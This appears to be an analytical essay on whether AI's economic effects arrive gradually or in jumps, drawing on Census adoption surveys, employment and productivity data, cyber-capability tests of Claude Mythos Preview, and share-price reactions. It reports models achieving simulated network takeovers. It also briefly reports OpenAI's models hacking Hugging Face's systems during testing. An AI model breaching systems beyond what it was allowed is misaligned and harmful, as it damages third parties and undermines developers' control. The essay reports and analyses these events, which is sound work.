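The US Census Bureau runs the best regular survey of AI use by businesses, the Business Trends and Outlook Survey. It goes to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, and six rounds cover the full panel of 1.2 million (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Until November 2025, the survey asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". By September 2025, about 10% of firms said yes.

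The Bureau then began asking about AI in "any of its business functions", so a bakery that used AI to write its advertisements but not to make bread could now say yes. The first round with the new wording, for 3–16 November, put AI use at 17.3%, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultant Kent Applied that tracks the Census figures.

The two series word the question differently, so joining them would show a misleading jump in adoption of about 7 percentage points in the month when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Adoption then took nearly eleven months to rise another 7 points with the wording unchanged. The gap is even more misleading among firms with at least 250 employees, whose rate was about 12% under the old wording and about 30% by early 2026 under the new wording.

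The new series itself has no jump. Averaging six rounds at a time covers the whole panel once and removes much of the noise.

| Twelve weeks ending | Average share of firms using AI | Rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2026 | 17.9% | |
| 19 April | 18.9% | 1.0 |
| 12 July | 20.8% | 1.9 |
| 4 October | 23.3% | 2.5 |

Adoption is accelerating faster than it would in the lower half of a standard S-curve, where some acceleration is normal. Even after the logarithmic correction for percentage shares, the three rises get larger, from 0.07 to 0.12 to 0.15. This is good evidence that business adoption has not stalled. It also fits steep, smooth growth better than a response to one launch, because adoption rose by no more than 1.1 points in any single round and the rate hardly changed in the weeks after Opus 4.5 came out.

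We can't tell when the acceleration started, because the only official series that might have dated it, from the Census, changed its question between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. Several sources had suggested a plateau in 2025. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* estimates that the share of workers using AI, on the old Census question, had fallen by a percentage point to 11%. It also cites a survey in which daily use of generative AI at work rose only from 12.1% to 12.6% of working-age adults between August 2024 and August 2025. In another survey, by Jon Hartley and colleagues, use at work fell from 46% to 37% in three months, which is hard to believe as a real change in behaviour. If adoption did stall in 2025, it must have started growing again between that autumn and the following spring.

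The Bureau has since reworded the question again. Because of an executive order, it has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI" since 19 October, with a note that this used to be called artificial intelligence. The list of examples also changed, and now includes marketing, coding and data analysis. The overall rate went from 24.6% to 24.2%, then to 25.0%. Such small changes are normal for this survey, so the wording may not have mattered much. In health care and social assistance, the rate fell by 3 points when the wording changed, but it had also risen by more than 3 points between two rounds with identical wording.

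### What firms do after they adopt

The survey counts a firm as a user if it has used AI once in two weeks, so its main figure is a poor measure of how much has changed inside the firm. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used an extra set of Census questions from November 2025 to January 2026 to examine how firms use AI. About 18% of firms, employing 32% of workers, used it in at least one business function. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50% to 60% did.

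Of the firms that had adopted AI, 57% used it in three functions or fewer, most often sales and marketing, strategy, or IT. Workers used AI in 23% of firms, more than the share of firms that had adopted it in any function. Some workers were evidently using it without their firm having decided to adopt it, as critics of the gradual view expected. But 65% of the firms where workers used AI limited it to three tasks or fewer. Workers mostly used it to write, analyse documents and search for information.

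Firms expected adoption to reach 22% within six months. The twelve-week average was still below 21% in the early summer, and single survey rounds first passed 22% in August. Businesses seem to have underestimated how long adoption would take, but only by a couple of months.

Managers' own use is also shallow. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). More than two thirds of the executives used AI regularly, but the average across all of them was only 1.5 hours a week. They also report that 69% of firms use AI, far above the Census figure, but the two surveys ask different questions and reach different firms, so the difference can't be read as growth in adoption.

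That average had grown by about half in just under a year, according to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese summary of the survey. So hours of use were rising faster than the share of firms using AI. If hours kept growing by half each year, they would reach 15 a week in almost six years.

### Jobs

In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than 90% of firms reported that AI had had no effect on employment over the previous three years. Bonney and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Census data, with only 2% reporting employment reductions. Both surveys depend on managers knowing whether AI has affected employment. A manager who leaves a vacancy unfilled because the team is coping well may never connect that decision with AI.

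Bonney and colleagues also compared firms statistically and found that employment tended to fall in those that had put AI into more of their business functions or had invested in it operationally. After allowing for both factors, they found no such link where workers only used AI for individual tasks. This doesn't prove that AI caused the losses, because firms that are already cutting costs may adopt AI to cut them further. But the pattern suggests that the early effects on jobs, if any, come from the reorganisation that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be slow.

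Young workers may feel the effects first, since employers can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used payroll records to estimate that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed work. That is a large effect for under three years, averaging about 0.4 percentage points a month. The estimate allows for shocks that hit whole firms, but other causes that affect the same occupations, such as the end of the pandemic boom in technology hiring, are hard to rule out.

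As with programmers' jobs, a sudden cut in hiring would open this gap only gradually. If firms hired 20% fewer beginners for exposed jobs, and beginners stayed in the age group for four years, the number employed would fall by about 5% after one year and 20% after four. The sudden change would be visible in hiring data but would appear in employment data only as a change in slope.

Data on job advertisements respond sooner. Firooz and colleagues report that the share of US job postings that ask for AI skills rose from about 0.5% in 2010 to more than 2.5% in 2025, with faster growth since 2023. But the available figures are too coarse to show whether any part of the rise took only a few months, and they measure employers' demand for people who can work with AI, not the jobs that AI has replaced.

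American executives predict that AI will cut employment at their firms by 1.2% over the next three years. Across the whole US workforce, that would be nearly 2 million jobs. National employment figures would clearly show the loss if it all came in one quarter. Spread evenly over three years, it would be about 50,000 jobs a month, which is less than the margin of error in the official estimate of a single month's change, so it could go unnoticed for a long time.

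### Profit and productivity

Few firms have seen an effect on productivity so far. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89% reported none over the previous three years, and AI had raised sales per employee by an average of 0.29%. If the other 11% of firms account for the whole increase, their average gain was about 2.6%. Executives expect a further 1.4% gain over the next three years, almost five times as much, although 60% expect no effect at their own firms. American executives expect the most, at 2.3%.

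These answers fit gradual change, but they would also fit the low part of a J-curve or the early part of an exponential. Managers' forecasts can't show which pattern is right, because managers have a reason to predict that their spending will pay off. The survey also ended in January 2026, before most of Anthropic's burst of revenue growth.

Profit is hard to interpret, even at the companies that sell AI. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, although its revenue rose by almost half. It paid more for computing and recorded $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' charitable donations. Competition may force the companies that buy AI to pass the savings on to customers, in which case productivity would rise without increasing their profits.

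The national accounts are also a problem, because they usually treat bought and rented software differently. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) explain in a preliminary draft, *Is Software Eating the World?*, that firms increasingly rent AI as a cloud service. If a bank buys $10 million of software to use for years, statisticians record $10 million of investment, which counts towards GDP. If it rents the same capability, they usually treat the payment as a running cost, like electricity, so it adds nothing to GDP unless the bank's own output rises.

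Price statistics cause a second error when they miss improvements in quality. Suppose the price of a unit of AI falls by 20% and each unit does 25% more useful work. The quality-adjusted price has fallen by 36%, because 0.8 ÷ 1.25 is 0.64. A statistician who misses the improvement will record only the 20% fall and underestimate how much AI output has grown. Dollar revenue also misses improvements in quality, so the use of Claude has probably grown faster than Anthropic's sales.

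Bontadini and colleagues also give a reason to be careful about crediting recent productivity growth to generative AI. They attribute roughly half of US labour productivity growth, and half of its acceleration after 2017, to making and using software. That acceleration began five years before ChatGPT, so part of the increase in productivity growth between the early 2010s and 2026 came from older software. Their estimates of how firms use AI alongside other inputs are consistent with firms having invested too little in reorganising around it, which is the bottleneck that the gradual view emphasises.

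### What quarterly statistics could detect

Anthropic's booked revenue rose by $6.8 billion between the first and second quarters of 2026. The US economy produces more than $7.5 trillion in a quarter. Even if the whole increase had come from American customers and added to GDP, it would have been less than 0.1% of quarterly output. If customers got five times the value they paid for, the effect would still have been under 0.5%, which is smaller than the normal variation from one quarter to the next.

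The more productivity growth normally varies from quarter to quarter, the larger a jump must be to stand out. Suppose quarterly growth has a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points, a plausible figure for the US. A jump within one quarter would then need to be about 1.4%, or two standard deviations. Firms that used AI in early 2026 employed about a third of American workers. If they also produce a third of output, they would all have to raise their productivity by more than 4% in the same quarter to cause such a jump.

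A lasting rise in the growth rate is much harder to see. If it adds d percentage points a quarter, the time needed for average growth to stand out by two standard errors is:

quarters needed = (2 × 0.7 ÷ d)²

If AI raised productivity growth by one percentage point a year, the increase would take almost eight years to detect. The productivity gain that American executives expect, 2.3% over three years, would take about thirteen years to detect. Both estimates assume that we know the old growth rate exactly and that nothing else changes, so the real wait would be longer.

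Quarterly figures for the whole economy can therefore rule out a very large jump, but they can't yet distinguish gradual change from steep, smooth growth or from no effect. A jump in a single industry would be easier to find in that industry's figures, but most official US productivity statistics for individual industries come out only once a year, too rarely to show one.

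## Where can impact jump without wide adoption?

AI's impact can jump where a few actors are enough to cause it. One attacker can break into a network, one laboratory can speed up its own research, and investors can reprice an industry in a day, all without the typical firm adopting anything. Impact arrives more smoothly when it depends on many people changing what they do, because they change at different times.

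### Attacking software and repairing it

The best evidence of a jump in AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. One test simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute thinks would take a person about 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts.

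In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. That rise could be luck, because two equally good versions with ten attempts each could differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time. But the newer version was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

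Mythos Preview completed about two thirds of the steps in the attack, compared with half for Opus 4.6, which looks like ordinary progress. But it achieved a complete takeover in three in ten attempts, while Opus 4.6 never did. Long jobs can produce this pattern because most of their value comes at the end. The improvement came from a better model, though, so it isn't evidence of a product overhang.

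Attackers can also use a system that would be too unreliable for most employers. A firm might not use a tool if it had to redo seven jobs out of ten, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success.

Real networks would be harder to attack. The simulated one had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, whereas a failed attack on a real company may put its staff on guard. The AI Security Institute concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access to the network, but it can't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The Decoder reports that the institute is building tests with active defences.

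The same ability helps defenders find flaws before attackers do. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release and gave it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their software in the first month, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

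Anthropic also searched for flaws in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) shows how many possible flaws its models have found and what happened to them. The November figures include flaws found by other Claude models. The May figures are from The Decoder.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November | Later figure ÷ earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
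| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 | 1.6 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 3.4 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 | 3.5 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 3.2 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 | 2.5 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 6.5 |

The burst of newly found flaws did not lead to a similar burst of fixes. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week, while maintainers patched about 23. The number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled to 4,458. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

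That estimate is probably too pessimistic. Anthropic sends many reports without an independent check, so some will be false alarms, and maintainers may decide some real flaws aren't worth fixing. Anthropic also misses some patches that maintainers release without announcing them. But a patch protects only the people who install it, and the dashboard doesn't count how many do.

Reporting and patching flaws are both slow. Only about one in seven of the possible flaws has been reported to a maintainer, and about one in eight of those has a patch. Anthropic calls human checking the "rate limiting step" in reporting flaws. Some maintainers have asked it to slow down because they need more time to design patches. A patch for a serious flaw takes two weeks on average.

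Repairs go much faster when one organisation controls the code. Anthropic says that business customers used the generally available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and that they were this fast because they were fixing their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. These counts mix flaws of different severity, and nobody has published how much searching went into each Firefox version. Still, the contrast with open-source software suggests that repairs are slow mostly for organisational reasons, and that a few large software companies could cause a jump in repairs too.

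Most of these figures come from the company that sells the model. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. He also finds it odd that so few of the flaws have patches, and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust it without seeing the details. The dashboard partly addresses this last objection by giving details of a flaw once the disclosure period ends. It also includes a digital fingerprint of each earlier finding, so outsiders can later check that Anthropic hasn't changed its claims. The dashboard doesn't show whether Mythos is better than other models, which would require having several models search the same code with the same budget.

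### Holding a capability back

Restricted release deliberately spreads a launch over time. Anthropic started Project Glasswing with about 50 partners in April and added about 150 organisations in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It said in May that no company had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing models like Mythos Preview, and that it wanted defenders to have a head start. OpenAI has also restricted some of GPT-6 Astra's cyber features.

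In effect, this policy deliberately creates an overhang, since the capability exists but most people can't use it. If a developer lifts the restriction all at once, the delay won't have made the jump any smoother, and will have made it smaller only if defenders used the time to fix flaws. Nearly seven months after Project Glasswing began, maintainers had patched about an eighth of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. If attackers had got an equally good model on 2 November, most of those flaws would still have been there to find. So for open-source software, the head start has mainly postponed the danger, while companies that fix their own code have probably gained more from it.

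The delay also depends on what other developers do. In May, Anthropic expected many companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview soon, and acknowledged that generally available models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. If Schneier is right that rival models are just as good, restricting Mythos Preview causes very little delay.

In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue for a policy of resilience, which means preparing institutions to adapt to unpredictable harms instead of trying to prevent them all. The AI Security Institute and Anthropic both recommend ordinary precautions that fit this approach, such as prompt updates, strict access controls and thorough logs. Some of these protect an organisation even when a flaw has no patch, so a model that is better at attacking doesn't necessarily lead to more successful attacks.

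But thousands of organisations have to adopt those precautions, with the usual delays, and an attacker can target whichever is furthest behind. The argument that slow adoption smooths impact therefore applies much more to defence than to attack. Attacks could jump while protection is still spreading.

AI can cause harm before it is deployed, as an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI's models hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during OpenAI's own testing, before any customer was involved. OpenAI paused some training after discovering this. The incident is a counterexample to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, which they say gives society many chances to step in.

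A step in harm would have to appear in the number of successful attacks or in the losses from them. One incident doesn't establish a step, and a long list of unpatched flaws shows only that one has become easier to cause.

### AI research inside the laboratories

An AI company can use its own models without persuading a customer, and its staff know the tools well. Anthropic's research appears to have changed quickly in 2026, judging by its own figures. The company rates how much of its AI research and development Claude does, using a scale devised by Epoch AI. At level 3, the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and at level 5 nobody needs to be involved.

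Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time. By comparison, the software company that set out to double its engineers' output took ten months to do it.

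Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work, and that no standard method exists yet. Outsiders may be able to check the figures later, because Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access to its records.

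Even if the ratings are accurate, the scale can make steady progress look sudden, because many tasks may cross into level 4 at about the same time. Two readings six months apart also can't show whether the share rose gradually or in a step. A standard S-curve through both points would pass 50% in about October 2026 and 90% by about February 2027. If the share is still near 26% in early 2027, the rise will look more like a single jump.

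The index also measures who does the work, not how fast the research goes. As Cherny noted, code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Deciding what research to do may be less of a barrier than it was. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025.

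Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress. That counts against a very large effect from AI, but the company could have reported the same result if AI had made progress 50% faster.

### Could the feedback sustain itself?

Better AI models can help researchers build the next ones, a feedback loop that ordinary products lack. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask how strong this loop would have to be for progress to keep speeding up without more researchers or computing power, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration.

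The loop starts with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train an equally capable model. Greater efficiency leads to more capable AI, which makes research more productive, which raises efficiency again. Progress speeds up by itself if a 1% gain in efficiency comes back round the loop as more than 1%. Cunningham and colleagues express the condition as a product:

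return to research × 6.5 × p > 1

Here p is the proportional rise in research productivity from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The 6.5 is the number of points gained when efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7. The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return at 1. The condition then holds if each extra point raises research productivity by more than about 15% (p > 0.15).

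They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025. Engineers at Anthropic said in a survey that Claude had made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% a point. To reach the threshold, the engineers would have had to become eleven or twelve times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would mean only about 4% a point.

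But the conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as in one estimate they list, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below their estimate of 9%. But research effort has probably been growing faster too, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

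An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Suppose the engineers' productivity rose to 1.5 times its original level over the first ten points, then to four times that original level over the last six. It would have grown 4% a point at first but 16% a point by the end, just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been getting stronger, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

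A temporary speed-up would fit the definition of a step better. Cunningham and colleagues call it a "growth spurt" and expect AI to help with some parts of model training much more than others. For example, if software uses its chips at 50% of their maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. Progress would be fast while AI made such improvements, then continue at its old rate from the higher level it had reached.

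Neither kind of speed-up has to reach the wider economy. The loop only needs AI to be good at improving algorithms, where a computer can often check the result. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think a "narrow" acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration might bring breakthroughs in mathematics and software but little change in messier work, although a narrow system could still discover methods that make AI better at everything else.

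Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect recursive self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, because of the same limits outside the AI system. The clearest example is computing power, which researchers need to test ideas, and new algorithms may not help much without larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues add that local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

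This reply is strong on physical limits but weaker on institutional ones. A laboratory can change how it does research without the agreement of a hospital, a court or a cautious customer. But most of the economic benefit of a better model still depends on other people adopting it. A jump in research would therefore reach most industries after the usual delays, but it could reach cybersecurity much sooner, because a few attackers or software companies can use the new capability directly.

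### Share prices and expectations

In early 2026, share prices reacted within days to a new Anthropic product. On Friday 30 January, the company released plug-ins that adapted Cowork, its agent for office work, to fields such as law, finance and marketing. The following Tuesday, software, financial services and asset management shares lost $285 billion in value, according to Bloomberg Government. A Goldman Sachs basket of American software shares fell 6%.

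Shares fell most at companies whose products seemed to compete with the plug-ins. Thomson Reuters and LegalZoom each fell more than 15% that day (Zahn, 2026, *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week*). Anthropic's legal plug-in could review contracts and draft standard replies, which overlaps with software that Thomson Reuters sells (Marchese, *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business*).

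The plug-ins can't explain the whole fall in share prices. Oguh, Indyk and Masoni (2026), in *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks*, describe a decline that was already under way and deepened on the Tuesday. ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall* cites Reuters as reporting that the main American index of software companies had lost $830 billion in value after six days of losses. Goldman Sachs's group of stocks had also fallen further in a single day the previous April, because of tariffs.

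Still, this is one of the clearest reactions to a product rather than a model. Investors changed their minds about what AI could already do after Anthropic added instructions and connections to an existing agent. They did so before wide adoption, since hardly any law firms could have cancelled their software in two working days.

Prices can move this fast because a share is worth what investors expect the company to earn over many years. Suppose they come to believe that AI will eventually take a share s of a company's profits, which would otherwise have stayed level, and that the loss will arrive with the same pattern of lags as in the simple model of adoption. The price should fall immediately by:

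s ÷ (1 + r × T)

Here T is the mean lag in years and r is the yearly rate at which investors discount future profits. With a loss of 30% and a discount rate of 8%, the price falls by 29% if the mean lag is three months and by 21% if it is five years. In both cases, the whole fall happens on the day investors change their minds.

Share prices are therefore a poor test of how quickly AI will spread. A 15% fall is consistent with an expected profit loss of about 15% within months, or of 21% with a mean lag of five years. It could also reflect a small chance of a much larger loss. Someone who accepts the gradual view might still have sold Thomson Reuters shares that Tuesday.

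Investors may also have been wrong. When people lost faith in rapid AI progress after GPT-5's disappointing launch, Narayanan and Kapoor asked how reliable those people's evidence could have been if one product update changed their minds. The same question applies to investors who reacted to a few plug-ins. The fall in prices would count as a step only if it lasted, which can't be judged from figures for one day or one week.

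A lasting fall in a software company's share price can have real effects even if investors are wrong about AI. A company that pays staff partly in shares must give them more shares or risk losing people, and one that buys smaller firms with its shares can afford fewer firms. Managers may also cut jobs to reassure investors, in which case AI would have affected employment at the company before its customers changed how they work.
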